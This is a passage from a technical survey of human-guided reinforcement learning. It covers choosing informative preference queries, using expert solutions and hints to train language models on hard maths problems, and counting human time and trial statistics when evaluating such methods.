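In three simulated navigation tasks with sparse rewards, EARLY reached the expert's level more than 50 per cent faster than four other methods when a program gave the demonstrations. In a pilot study with 18 people, it again learned faster, took less of their time and felt less demanding. However, prediction errors carry little information about the task before the agent has seen a reward, so the method may choose poorly until the first demonstrations arrive.

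Comparisons require the least effort from the person, but each answer contains little information. A choice between two clips can supply at most one bit, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. An answer that picks one of 18 possible actions can supply up to log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. An agent that relies on comparisons therefore has more reason to choose its questions carefully.

### How to measure the value of a question

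The standard measure is expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about which reward model is right. To estimate it, the system keeps several reward models that fit the answers so far. Each one predicts the probability p that the person will prefer the first clip. The uncertainty in a prediction, in bits, is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

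The expected information gain is then

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

The first term measures all the uncertainty about the answer. The second measures the part that would remain even if the system knew which model was right, because people are inconsistent or the clips are equally good.

Suppose every model predicts a 50 per cent chance that the person will prefer the first clip. The average prediction is then also 50 per cent, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each model's own prediction has the same entropy. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0, so the person's answer cannot help to identify the right model.

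In the other, half the models predict 90 per cent and half predict 10 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent and its entropy is still 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the person prefers the first clip, the probability that the right model is among those that predicted 90 per cent rises from 50 to 90 per cent. A rule that picked the comparison whose average prediction is closest to 50 per cent would rate these two questions equally.

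Related methods have mathematical guarantees. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) collects a batch of possible comparisons and selects from it using optimal experimental design, a statistical technique for choosing the most informative measurements. Several people can answer the selected questions at the same time. In experiments, the method was competitive with RL on the true reward after a small number of comparisons. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which may not be true for behaviour that people judge from video.

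### Asking about what the person overlooked

People can attend to only a few things at once, so a demonstration may show some parts of a task carefully and others carelessly. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person. A system that treats every part of the demonstration as deliberate could infer that distance from the person doesn't matter.

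Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use gaps in a person's demonstrations to choose which comparisons to ask for. Their system sorts the features of a task into three groups: well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect poorly taught features, and a language model to identify irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table. It then adjusts its estimate of how much each feature matters, keeping what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, erasing what they suggested about poorly taught ones, and assuming that irrelevant ones have almost no weight. The comparisons with the highest information gain are then mostly about the poorly taught features.

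In simulation, the method recovered the intended reward faster than standard active selection. The advantage averaged 13.0 per cent after five comparisons and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gap, 30.8 per cent, came after four comparisons in one of 20 test configurations. Much of the improvement seems to come from discarding misleading evidence, which the standard method has to use its first questions to correct.

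The system can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about. In one study, 12 participants each answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the adjusted estimate and with and without an explanation. The adjusted estimate and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced participants' workload. The researchers told participants what the robot should take into account and gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test what happens when the system misidentifies those features.

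Explanations can narrow a person's attention too much. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give it. Merker and colleagues suggest directing attention more broadly as the gaps close, but they have not tested this.

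They also compared the workload of answering these questions with that of physically guiding a robot through corrective demonstrations, using data from a separate group of 12 people. Answering questions was far less physically demanding, with an average rating of 3.8 compared with 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so judging clips may take as much mental effort as demonstrating.

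### Why random questions are hard to beat

Choosing questions at random often works as well as choosing them by uncertainty. Ibarz and colleagues found that, in Atari games, selecting clips by the reward model's uncertainty was no better than selecting them at random.

Poor estimates of uncertainty are one likely reason. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people adjusting an assistive device, such as a powered leg brace. Each simulated user tried a new setting and said whether it was better than the last one. The system had to learn how the settings affected the user and which effects the user valued. When eight different outcomes could matter to the user, the number of comparisons needed to reduce prediction errors to 10 per cent was:

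| How the system chose the next setting | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| By information gain | 563 |
| By a method that looks one step ahead | 413 |

Choosing by information gain also saved questions when there were fewer outcomes. But the advantage shrank as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested, this method needed more comparisons than random choice.

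Park and Collins explain that in a space with many dimensions, most regions contain almost no data. Models that agree about familiar cases make very different predictions about these regions, so the formula gives questions about them a high value. Many of the answers then resolve disagreements between models about outcomes that have little bearing on what the user wants. The system also has to predict how a setting will affect the user, so the comparison it produces may differ from the informative one it selected.

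Park and Collins's method avoids this by estimating how much each question would reduce uncertainty across a set of settings near the boundary between better and worse. It kept its advantage as the number of outcomes grew. But 413 comparisons at two minutes each would take almost 14 hours, and they have not yet tested the method on people.

Some questions that a learner is uncertain about are also impossible for a person to answer well. Judah and colleagues found that a method that chose questions only by disagreement kept asking about poles and bicycles that were already falling beyond recovery, where no action was right. Similarly, when people are asked to compare clips, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENIOR* that a reward model may be very uncertain about a clip in which the robot hardly moves, but a person has no good basis for judging it.

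Forcing a person to answer such a question can do harm. Suppose two groups of models predict 90 and 10 per cent, as in the example above, but the person sees no difference between the clips and picks one at random. The system still raises the probability of one group to 90 per cent, so it becomes more certain without having learned anything.

Ni and colleagues select pairs of clips in which the robot moves a lot and in clearly different directions. This method and a bonus for exploring states that people seem to prefer together raised average success on six simulated tasks from 53 to 86 per cent with one learning method and from 54 to 97 per cent with another. The figures don't show how much of the gain came from clearer questions. A program made the comparisons and could judge confusing clips as easily as clear ones, so the simulations didn't test the main expected benefit, which is that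 people would find clearer clips easier to judge.

Selecting questions also changes the training data. A model that learns mostly from strange or borderline cases may do worse on ordinary ones. In Park and Collins's simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to worse predictions than choosing them at random on the easiest comparisons, where one outcome was clearly better. Judah and colleagues' method reduces this risk by giving more weight to states the policy often reaches. Without this weighting, the method performed worse on cart-pole and very poorly on bicycle balancing.

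A small study shows that badly chosen questions can hinder learning and make more work for the people answering them. In *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Niu and Gu, 2020), five participants guided a simulated four-legged robot through a maze by clicking on subgoals. In one version, the robot began each episode at a position where several policies disagreed most about the next subgoal. This version had a lower success rate than plain DAgger and required more demonstrations, and participants found it more physically demanding.

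The most successful version collected subgoals as DAgger does, without selecting questions, but deleted some of the most recent examples after a failed episode. It always deleted the last example and deleted earlier ones with rapidly falling probability (37 per cent for the second-last and 14 per cent for the third-last). Its success rate passed 60 per cent in fewer than 100 episodes. With five participants the ranking is uncertain, but discarding doubtful answers may sometimes help more than choosing better questions.

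Before relying on a selection rule, a designer should compare it with random questions, using the same number of answers from the same kind of person. Without that comparison, the fact that SPARQ halved the number of questions would have looked like evidence that its trigger worked. If there are too few answers for a proper test, it is reasonable to choose some of the questions at random, let people skip any they cannot answer, and use the answers to the random questions to check whether the model still predicts ordinary judgements correctly.

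## Helping language models with problems they never solve

A language model learning to solve maths problems also has a sparse reward. Its state is the problem plus the text it has written so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After thousands of tokens, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For programming problems, automatic tests replace the known answer. Nobody has to judge the attempts, so experts mostly help by giving worked solutions, hints and corrections.

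### How the learning signal vanishes

A common algorithm for this training is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no value function. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

If one of 16 attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.0625, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +0.94 and each failure has an advantage of −0.06. If all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance* (Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantages are still zero when every attempt fails.

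If a model solves a problem in 0.1 per cent of its attempts, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a success is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6 per cent. A hint that raises the success rate to 20 per cent raises this chance to 1 − 0.8^16, or 97 per cent. The training signal also gets stronger. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, points out that the sum of the positive advantages in a group is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This sum is largest when half the attempts succeed. With 16 attempts, eight successes give a sum of 4, and one success gives 0.94.

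Many problems give a model no reward to learn from, because it never solves them. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved fewer than half the problems in a large maths collection, even with 32 attempts at each. They first tried remedies that need no expert. Rewarding more varied text made the model's output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Adding easier problems, in the hope that the skills would carry over, made results worse. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved them in 13.6 per cent of attempts, but this fell to 2.2 per cent when 1,000 easy problems were added to the training. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards and holds back progress on the others.

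### Copying expert solutions

The simplest way to use expert solutions is supervised training on them before RL, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. In Qu and colleagues' tests, this seriously harmed the model's performance. After training on complete expert solutions, the model solved the hard problems in 2.0 per cent of attempts, and its score on a separate competition, AIME 2025, fell from 48.1 to 33.9 per cent. Long training made it memorise the solutions, leaving too little variety for RL. When training stopped early, the model could not write reliably in either its own style or the expert's.

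Copying a stronger model's solutions sometimes helps. In *MINTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on such solutions before running GRPO. Its average maths score was 25.2 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for GRPO alone. With a 4-billion-parameter learner, the same preparation slightly lowered the maths score but raised the programming score from 65.8 to 70.8 per cent. The stronger model belonged to the same family as the learners, so its solutions were probably closer to what they would have written.

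LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), adds a stronger model's solution to the GRPO group as if the learner had written it. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) used one expert solution and seven of the learner's own attempts per problem. If all seven fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the expert solution has an advantage of +0.875 before any division by the standard deviation. If six of the seven succeed, its advantage drops to +0.125, so the expert solution has less influence as the learner improves.

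The learner may consider some of the expert's most useful tokens very unlikely, and an ordinary update would hardly change their probabilities. LUFFY therefore passes each expert token's probability u through the function u/(u + 0.1), according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The slope of this function, 0.1/(u + 0.1)², multiplies the usual update by about 8.3 for a token with a probability of 1 per cent and by 0.1 for one at 90 per cent.

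Later comparisons do not show a consistent benefit from LUFFY. In one set of maths tests, it scored 46.9 per cent with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 48.8 with solutions by Gemini 3 Pro, while GRPO without an expert scored 47.6. Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on their hard problems with human reference solutions.

### Learning from 128 demonstrations

LUFFY needs an expert solution for every problem, which is expensive if people have to write them. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) tested whether 128 randomly chosen demonstrations would be enough. Their method, FEST, runs ordinary GRPO on about 46,000 problems, only 128 of which come with demonstrations; for the rest, it uses only the final answers. On the 128 problems, it trains the model to make the demonstration more likely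 and its own attempt less likely.

With so few examples, the model could easily memorise them. FEST guards against this by multiplying each update by a weight that falls as the model learns the demonstration:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp[β(r⁺ − r⁻)])

Here r⁺ is how much the log-probability of the demonstration has risen since the start of training, and r⁻ is the same quantity for the model's own attempt. Both start at zero, so the weight starts at 0.5. With β = 0.01, the weight falls to 0.12 once r⁺ exceeds r⁻ by 200, which is a small difference per token in a solution of several thousand tokens.

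On six maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 42.4 per cent with FEST and 39.8 per cent with pure RL. With the same 128 demonstrations, LUFFY reached only 37.9. Each part of FEST mattered:

| Training on the 128 demonstrations | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (pure RL) | 39.8 |
| Copying with a constant weight | 37.3 |
| Copying with a falling weight | 39.9 |
| Pushing down the model's own attempts with a falling weight, without copying | 28.8 |
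| Full FEST | 42.4 |

With two other random sets of 128 demonstrations, the same version of FEST scored 41.3 and 41.2 per cent. Its gain over pure RL therefore ranged from about 1.4 to 2.6 points, while repeated sampling of answers from one trained model gave a standard deviation of about one point. Yan and colleagues also found that pure RL with a higher learning rate matched an earlier method that used the full set of demonstrations. Earlier papers may therefore have overstated the benefit of expert solutions by comparing them with poorly tuned RL.

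### POPE: starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it work out the rest. The logic is the same as in Salimans and Chen's backward curriculum, with part of a written solution in place of a saved game state. It works as follows:

1. Select problems that the model fails in all of 128 attempts, and obtain an expert solution to each.
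2. Cut each solution at several evenly spaced points, and let the model try to continue from each one.
3. Keep the shortest opening, or prefix, from which the model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, choose a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
4. Add the prefix to the problem, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
5. Train with RL on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems.

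The expert's text is part of the question, so training never makes the model more likely to write it. This text can be a modest hint. One problem asks for the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions, and the expert's text stops after suggesting a sequence to try, in which each number is a small multiple of the one before.

The table gives results without hints. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

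| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 (%) | Hard problems, pass@16 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (%) | HMMT 2025, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Supervised, on prefixes with the model's own successful continuations | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| RL on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE on hard problems | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
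| RL on hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| POPE on hard and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The second supervised row is a useful control because that model was trained to imitate the same prefixes that POPE used. Running RL on it afterwards made virtually no more problems solvable than ordinary RL did. Expert text therefore helped as a starting point, even though training the model to copy it was harmful.

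The model had trained on the hard problems, so its scores on them measure learning, not generalisation. The AIME and HMMT competitions are a better test of general skill. Once training included 1,000 easy problems, POPE added nothing on AIME but still added 3.4 points on HMMT, which is usually harder.

The untrained model scored slightly above zero on problems it had supposedly never solved. A model can fail 128 times in a row and still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Those rare successes probably explain how ordinary RL made progress without hints, and POPE might have shown a larger advantage on problems the model truly could not solve.

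### Why practice with a hint can help without it

Suppose a hint always places the agent at position 15 of the 20-position cliff. The agent soon learns the last five steps, but without the hint it still has to find its way to position 15. Unlike the backward curriculum, POPE keeps the same starting point throughout, so it is less obvious why the model would improve on the unguided problem.

Qu and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. In a guided attempt, the model may restate the hint in its own words, check it, or restart from an earlier point, and then succeed. This teaches it to continue from situations close to the start, some of which it could have reached without the hint. An unguided attempt then has to reach only one of those situations. The explanation also requires the model to follow instructions well, because it must build on text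 it would not have written.

They tested this by telling the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the hint. It solved more of the guided problems than before, but fewer of the unguided ones. In one example they examined closely, its unguided solution no longer used ideas from the hint. These results fit the explanation, but the instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

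The experiment also shows that success with hints can be a misleading measure of progress. *Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that even effective hints can produce updates that help the model more when it has hints than when it doesn't. POPE counters this with its unguided half. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a hint only after every unguided attempt has failed, and in its simplest form accepts a guided answer only if it scores higher than all the unguided ones.

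Beliaev argues that a fixed prefix becomes too easy as the model improves. His method lengthens or shortens the prefixes to keep the average success rate near 50 per cent, and withdraws them over the last fifth of training. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 2.1 times as many unseen problems as with GRPO alone, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 1.6 times as many. Both comparisons used equal computing for training, but did not count the computing used beforehand to measure the problems' difficulty.

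### When the expert solution gives away the answer

A longer hint makes success more likely, but it may also contain the answer. Because the reward depends only on the final result, a model that copies the answer gets the same reward as one that works it out. *Hide to Guide* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm by showing a model complete expert solutions during RL and testing it without them. The model averaged 41.0 per cent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 47.6 per cent for GRPO without any expert. On a test that required searching for information, the score fell from 45.6 to 23.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model had relied on the expert's search results instead of learning to search.

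SMEPO hides the parts of the expert's solution that could reveal the answer. In maths it blanks out every number, so "12 boxes of 7 pens make 84 pens" becomes "[blank] boxes of [blank] pens make [blank] pens". The masked solution still shows that the problem needs multiplication, but the model must find the values itself. For programming, SMEPO removes the expert's code and keeps the explanation around it. For search, it hides names that would reveal the answer or the route to it.

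SMEPO scored 50.3 per cent in maths and 48.8 in search. In programming, the average was 56.5 per cent for GRPO, 55.7 with full solutions and 59.0 with SMEPO. Full solutions did less harm there, possibly because copying a whole program is harder than copying a number. The researchers also varied what the model could see in maths:

| Visible part of the expert solution | Average maths score (%) |
|---|---|
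| Nothing (GRPO) | 47.6 |
| Everything | 41.0 |
| First 75 per cent | 46.1 |
| First 50 per cent | 44.7 |
| First 25 per cent | 47.1 |
| Everything except randomly chosen words | 39.1 |
| Everything except the final answer | 43.2 |
| Everything except the answer wherever it appears | 48.0 |
| Everything except numbers (SMEPO) | 50.3 |

Hiding the final answer was not enough, because the model could still get it from the intermediate values. Hiding random words was worse than hiding nothing, so the benefit did not come from simply showing less text.

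Part of the harm from full solutions may have come from the model practising with expert text throughout training and then having to work without it. However, SMEPO involved the same change and still beat GRPO, so the visible answers must account for much of the difference. The prefix rows are not a fair test of POPE, because POPE chooses a separate prefix for each problem and spends half of training on unguided versions. A designer using POPE should still check that a short prefix doesn't already contain the answer.

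### Correcting an attempt midway

Another option is to step in only after the learner makes a mistake, as the operator does in HIL-SERL. In Chen and colleagues' method, MInTRL, the learner writes a maths solution in pieces of 512 tokens. A reviewing model looks for the first wrong step, deletes that step and everything after it, writes up to 64 tokens of correction and lets the learner continue. It can review each attempt up to four times. The learner also makes some attempts without help, and their average reward is the baseline for calculating every advantage. After an initial phase, the learner practises without reviews.

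The table gives average scores on three maths and three programming benchmarks, in per cent.

| Learner | Subject | GRPO | Supervised training, then GRPO | MInTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Maths | 17.7 | 25.2 | 35.5 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Programming | 47.0 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| 4 billion parameters | Maths | 52.7 | 51.8 | 55.7 |
| 4 billion parameters | Programming | 65.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 |

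The weaker learner gained much more. The larger learner also surpassed its reviewer, which scored 43.1 per cent in maths, but most of its improvement came from practice, since GRPO alone reached 52.7 per cent. For every method, Chen and colleagues reported the model version that scored best on these same benchmarks, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

Results were best when the reviewer wrote about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens. When the reviewer wrote much more than that, the learner did worse than one trained the same way without corrections. Chen and colleagues argue that a few corrections lead to solutions the learner would rarely find, but many corrections produce text too unlike its own for it to learn from.

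### Human experts and stronger models

These methods are often described as learning from an expert, but in most of the tests the expert was another AI model.

| Method | Form of the guidance | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | A complete solution in the GRPO group | DeepSeek-R1 |
| FEST | 128 complete solutions to imitate | DeepSeek-R1 |
| POPE | The opening of a solution | People for some problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro for others |
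| Beliaev's method | An opening of adjustable length | DeepSeek-R1 |
| SMEPO | A solution with parts hidden | DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro and, for search, another AI system |
| MInTRL | Short corrections | A stronger Qwen model, or the learner's original version with extra information |

Results from model-written guidance may not apply to guidance written by people. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of trial, checking and revision that resemble the learner's own attempts, while people usually write much shorter solutions. Yan and colleagues cite a collection of 2,500 difficult questions that required 1,000 people with graduate degrees, even though they supplied only brief explanations. FEST uses few demonstrations, which would make hiring human experts more affordable, but its tests do not show whether 128 human solutions would work as well as model-written ones.

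POPE provides the most relevant evidence about guidance from people, but its results cannot be credited to human guidance alone. The paper often describes its solutions as human-written, but its appendix includes one that Gemini wrote, and the paper does not report separate results for the two sources. The solution it presents as human also states its key steps without proof, so it is a poor example of careful teaching.

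The source of guidance matters most for the strongest models, which have no better model to learn from. In one test of MInTRL, the reviewer was the learner's original version, given extra information about the problem. The average maths score rose to 52.3 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for GRPO. A stronger reviewer is therefore not essential, but someone or something still has to supply the information. *Beacon* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write hints for visual problems and has to discard any that Gemini cannot solve. A person who has solved such a problem could still provide a hint.

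For now, giving the model a short opening from an existing human solution looks like the most promising way to use that solution, because the model does not have to imitate its style. None of these studies trained the same model on the same problems twice, once with openings written by people and once with openings written by a stronger model, which would compare the two directly.

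## Measuring what the human contributed

When a method with human guidance beats pure RL, the guidance may not be the reason. The guided policy may have had more data or more robot time, or a person may have been intervening to help it during the test. To find out, researchers need to compare policies that differ in only one respect, and record people's time as carefully as the robot's.

### Four runs to compare

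Suppose a robot is learning to plug in a cable. An operator records 20 demonstrations, then watches 300 practice attempts and takes over when the robot gets stuck. Judging this method takes four runs.

| Run | What the policy learns from | What a comparison with the full method shows |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | Practice and the task's reward | The value of all the guidance |
| Imitation alone | The same demonstrations and corrections, without rewards | The value of learning from rewards |
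| RL with demonstrations only | 20 demonstrations and practice | The value of the corrections |
| Full method | Demonstrations, corrections and practice | – |

Each run should have the same robot time and the same human time. The HIL-SERL tests included all four runs, and gave the version without corrections ten times as many demonstrations.

On eight robot tasks, using imitation alone, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, compared adding 100 demonstrations with adding 100 corrected attempts to the same starting data. Average success rose from 25.6 per cent to 58.3 per cent with the demonstrations and to 93.9 per cent with the corrections. The corrections came in four rounds, with retraining after each. In two simulated tasks, collecting all 100 corrected attempts in a single batch did almost as well on one (89.2 against 92.8 per cent) and somewhat worse on the other (80.0 against 90.0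 per cent), so most of the benefit came from the corrections rather than the repeated retraining.

That comparison matched the number of recordings but not the operators' hours. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) instead fixed the collection time at two, four or eight hours. Eight hours was enough for either 160 recordings made with the robot, or 80 of those plus 400 recordings of people.

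Even RL alone depends on human work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that people define the problem, the possible actions and the reward. If an expert could write a helpful reward formula in the time it takes to give guidance, the comparison should also include RL with that formula.

### Counting people's time

Suppose each attempt in the cable project lasts 40 seconds and each reset 8 seconds. A demonstration then takes 48 seconds, the same time *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports for steering a robot arm through a task and resetting the scene. The operator controls the robot for 20 per cent of practice, compared with only 2 per cent under a rival method. The table gives the human time in minutes.

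| Work | Full method | Rival method | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 demonstrations | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Controlling the robot during practice | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Watching it | 160 | 196 | 200 |
| 300 resets | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 300 success labels, at 2 seconds each | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 296 | 296 | 280 |

The rival method cuts the time a person spends at the controls by 90 per cent, but total human time stays the same because someone still has to watch for danger and reset the scene. RL alone needs almost as much human time for the same reason. If a person has to be there anyway, corrections take very little extra time.

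Based on the totals, a fair comparison would also include two runs of imitation alone, one with the full method's data and one with 332 demonstrations, since 266 minutes after set-up is enough time to collect that many. RL alone should get about 19 more attempts. Robot time would then be nearly equal too, at between 255 and 266 minutes in every run.

The robot saves the operator's time only if it is safe to leave alone and can reset the scene itself. If the operator only had to answer ten calls of three minutes each, the total would fall to 86 minutes. Practising in simulation can also remove the need for supervision. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), one operator took an hour to record all the demonstrations in virtual reality and did not have to watch or reset the robot during training.

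Published figures often leave out the time people spend supervising. In Ai and colleagues' tests, takeover time per attempt fell by 72 per cent over four rounds, but operators watched throughout, and the researchers did not measure the operators' total time. The figure of 0.77 per cent human control in *UniIntervene++* also leaves out the time of the person standing by. *Mulligan* (2026), which compares the resources several systems need, notes that HIL-SERL's developers plotted the intervention rate but gave neither the number of interventions nor their total length. *Mulligan*'s own robot times leave out resets and pauses.

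The time a method saves can depend on whether we count the time the robot spends collecting data on its own. *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (2025) describes a robot that creates extra training data from one annotated demonstration. In simulation, ordinary cloning took 30.5 minutes of data collection. The new method saved 29.7 of those minutes if we count only manual work, but 12.7 if we also count the robot's collection time. The larger figure is right only if nobody has to stay with the robot while it collects data.

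A second worker can double the labour a recording takes, so *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) measures labour in person-seconds, including set-up, troubleshooting and resets. Recording on its robot took two people, one to steer and one to reset. For closing a laptop, 100 recordings of people doing the task themselves took 31 per cent less labour than 50 robot recordings, though the resulting policy scored lower (48 against 63 per cent). One-off work should be reported separately, since some measures leave it out. *RoboLineage* (2026), for example, counts collection, review and waiting that holds up the user, but not the initial set-up of the robot or hardware repairs.

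### Ways a comparison can mislead

Success during training may include the operator's work. Suppose the robot completes 90 of 100 practice attempts, but the operator takes over during 40 of those 90. The 90 per cent success rate then measures the robot and the operator together. Counting only the 50 unaided successes may understate the robot's ability, because it might have recovered on its own in some of the other 40. A separate test in which nobody intervenes avoids both errors.

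Unequal or unusually small budgets can also decide the result. In *Q-OIL*, four people trained simulated robots with six methods, for 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on another. HIL-SERL failed to learn within those limits, although it had reached 100 per cent success in its developers' longer tests. A short budget favours methods that improve quickly at first, so researchers should report success at several points during training.

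Testing only tasks on which RL alone scores zero makes guidance look indispensable. The results show that some help was necessary, but not how much, or whether RL would have succeeded with more practice. The tests should also include tasks that RL learns slowly, where the time saved can be measured, and some that it learns well. In the Atari tests, demonstrations were vital in *Montezuma's Revenge* but lowered the score in *Enduro*.

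### What a number of trials can support

A policy that succeeds in every trial may still have a true success rate below 100 per cent. If it succeeds in all n trials, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on its success rate is the value of p that satisfies

pⁿ = 0.05

With any lower success rate, the chance of n successes in a row would be less than 5 per cent.

| Result | Lower bound on the true success rate (%) |
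|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74 |
| 25 of 25 | 89 |
| 50 of 50 | 94 |
| 100 of 100 | 97 |

One or two failures considerably reduce the minimum success rate that a set of trials can support. Ai and colleagues report 23 successes in 25 trials for several tasks, which supports a true success rate of at least 77 per cent.

Comparing methods also requires enough trials to distinguish a real difference from luck. On a pouring task, *Q-OIL*'s method succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and a competing way of using corrections succeeded in 3 of 10. If the two policies were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur by luck about 9 per cent of the time. On a bag-packing task, the results were 15 of 30 and 0 of 30, a lead that equally good policies would produce about three times in a million.

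These calculations assume that the trials are independent. In one of Ai and colleagues' simulated tests, success averaged 80 per cent across five batches of 50 trials, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points between batches. If the trials were independent, the standard deviation would be about 5.7 points, so some batches were probably easier than others.

The bounds also apply only to the policy tested, and retraining may produce a better or worse policy. *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* therefore reports 100 simulated trials, ten for each of ten separately trained policies. This is better evidence about the method than 100 trials of one policy would be.

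### Simulated teachers

Programs often stand in for people, as in the Atari tests, but a program that always answers correctly makes a method look better than it would with a person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses six simulated teachers that compare pairs of clips using a true reward hidden from the agent.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always chooses the clip with the higher reward |
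| Inconsistent | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it sometimes chooses the worse clip |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns much |
| Undecided | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

In a 50-step clip, the short-sighted teacher gives about 65 per cent of the weight to the last ten steps.

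Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each combination. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did poorly with the inconsistent and mistaken ones. On the four-legged walking task, letting the teacher skip or declare a tie worked better than forcing a choice every time. Assuming that 10 per cent of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, barely helped with the mistaken teacher.

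The simulated teachers also answered far more questions than most people would. One algorithm used up to 20,000 comparisons on the robot-arm tasks, which would take a person almost 27 hours at the Atari study's rate of 750 an hour. *B-Pref* tested only tasks with frequent rewards, so it doesn't show how these flaws affect learning when rewards are sparse. It also gave each teacher only one flaw, whereas a real person may be inconsistent, short-sighted and tired at the same time.

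### Do simulated teachers predict results with people?

To build a more realistic teacher, *Q-OIL* first recorded eight people supervising robots on three simulated tasks. People tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, whereas the simulated expert in the RLIF study reacted to how bad the robot's latest action was.

They then ranked six training methods by final success with three simulated teachers and with four real people. The teacher that watched for stalled progress gave exactly the same ranking as the people. The teacher that reacted to single actions made HG-DAgger look better than it should have, and the one that took over at random did the same for HIL-SERL. A researcher who tests with an unsuitable simulated teacher could therefore pick the wrong method.

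Even the best teacher predicted individual takeovers poorly. It flagged 61 per cent of the moments when people were in control, but people were in control in only 17.5 per cent of the moments it flagged. The matching rankings come from only two tasks and four people, and the researchers' own method ranked first, so other groups need to repeat the test.

### GUIDE and tests with real people

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger study, with 50 people who had no training in the tasks or the algorithm. Each person watched an agent learn and moved a mouse pointer to score its behaviour continuously from bad to good. The system added these scores to the task's sparse reward. After ten minutes the person stopped, and a network trained to predict their scores provided the scores for another ten minutes.

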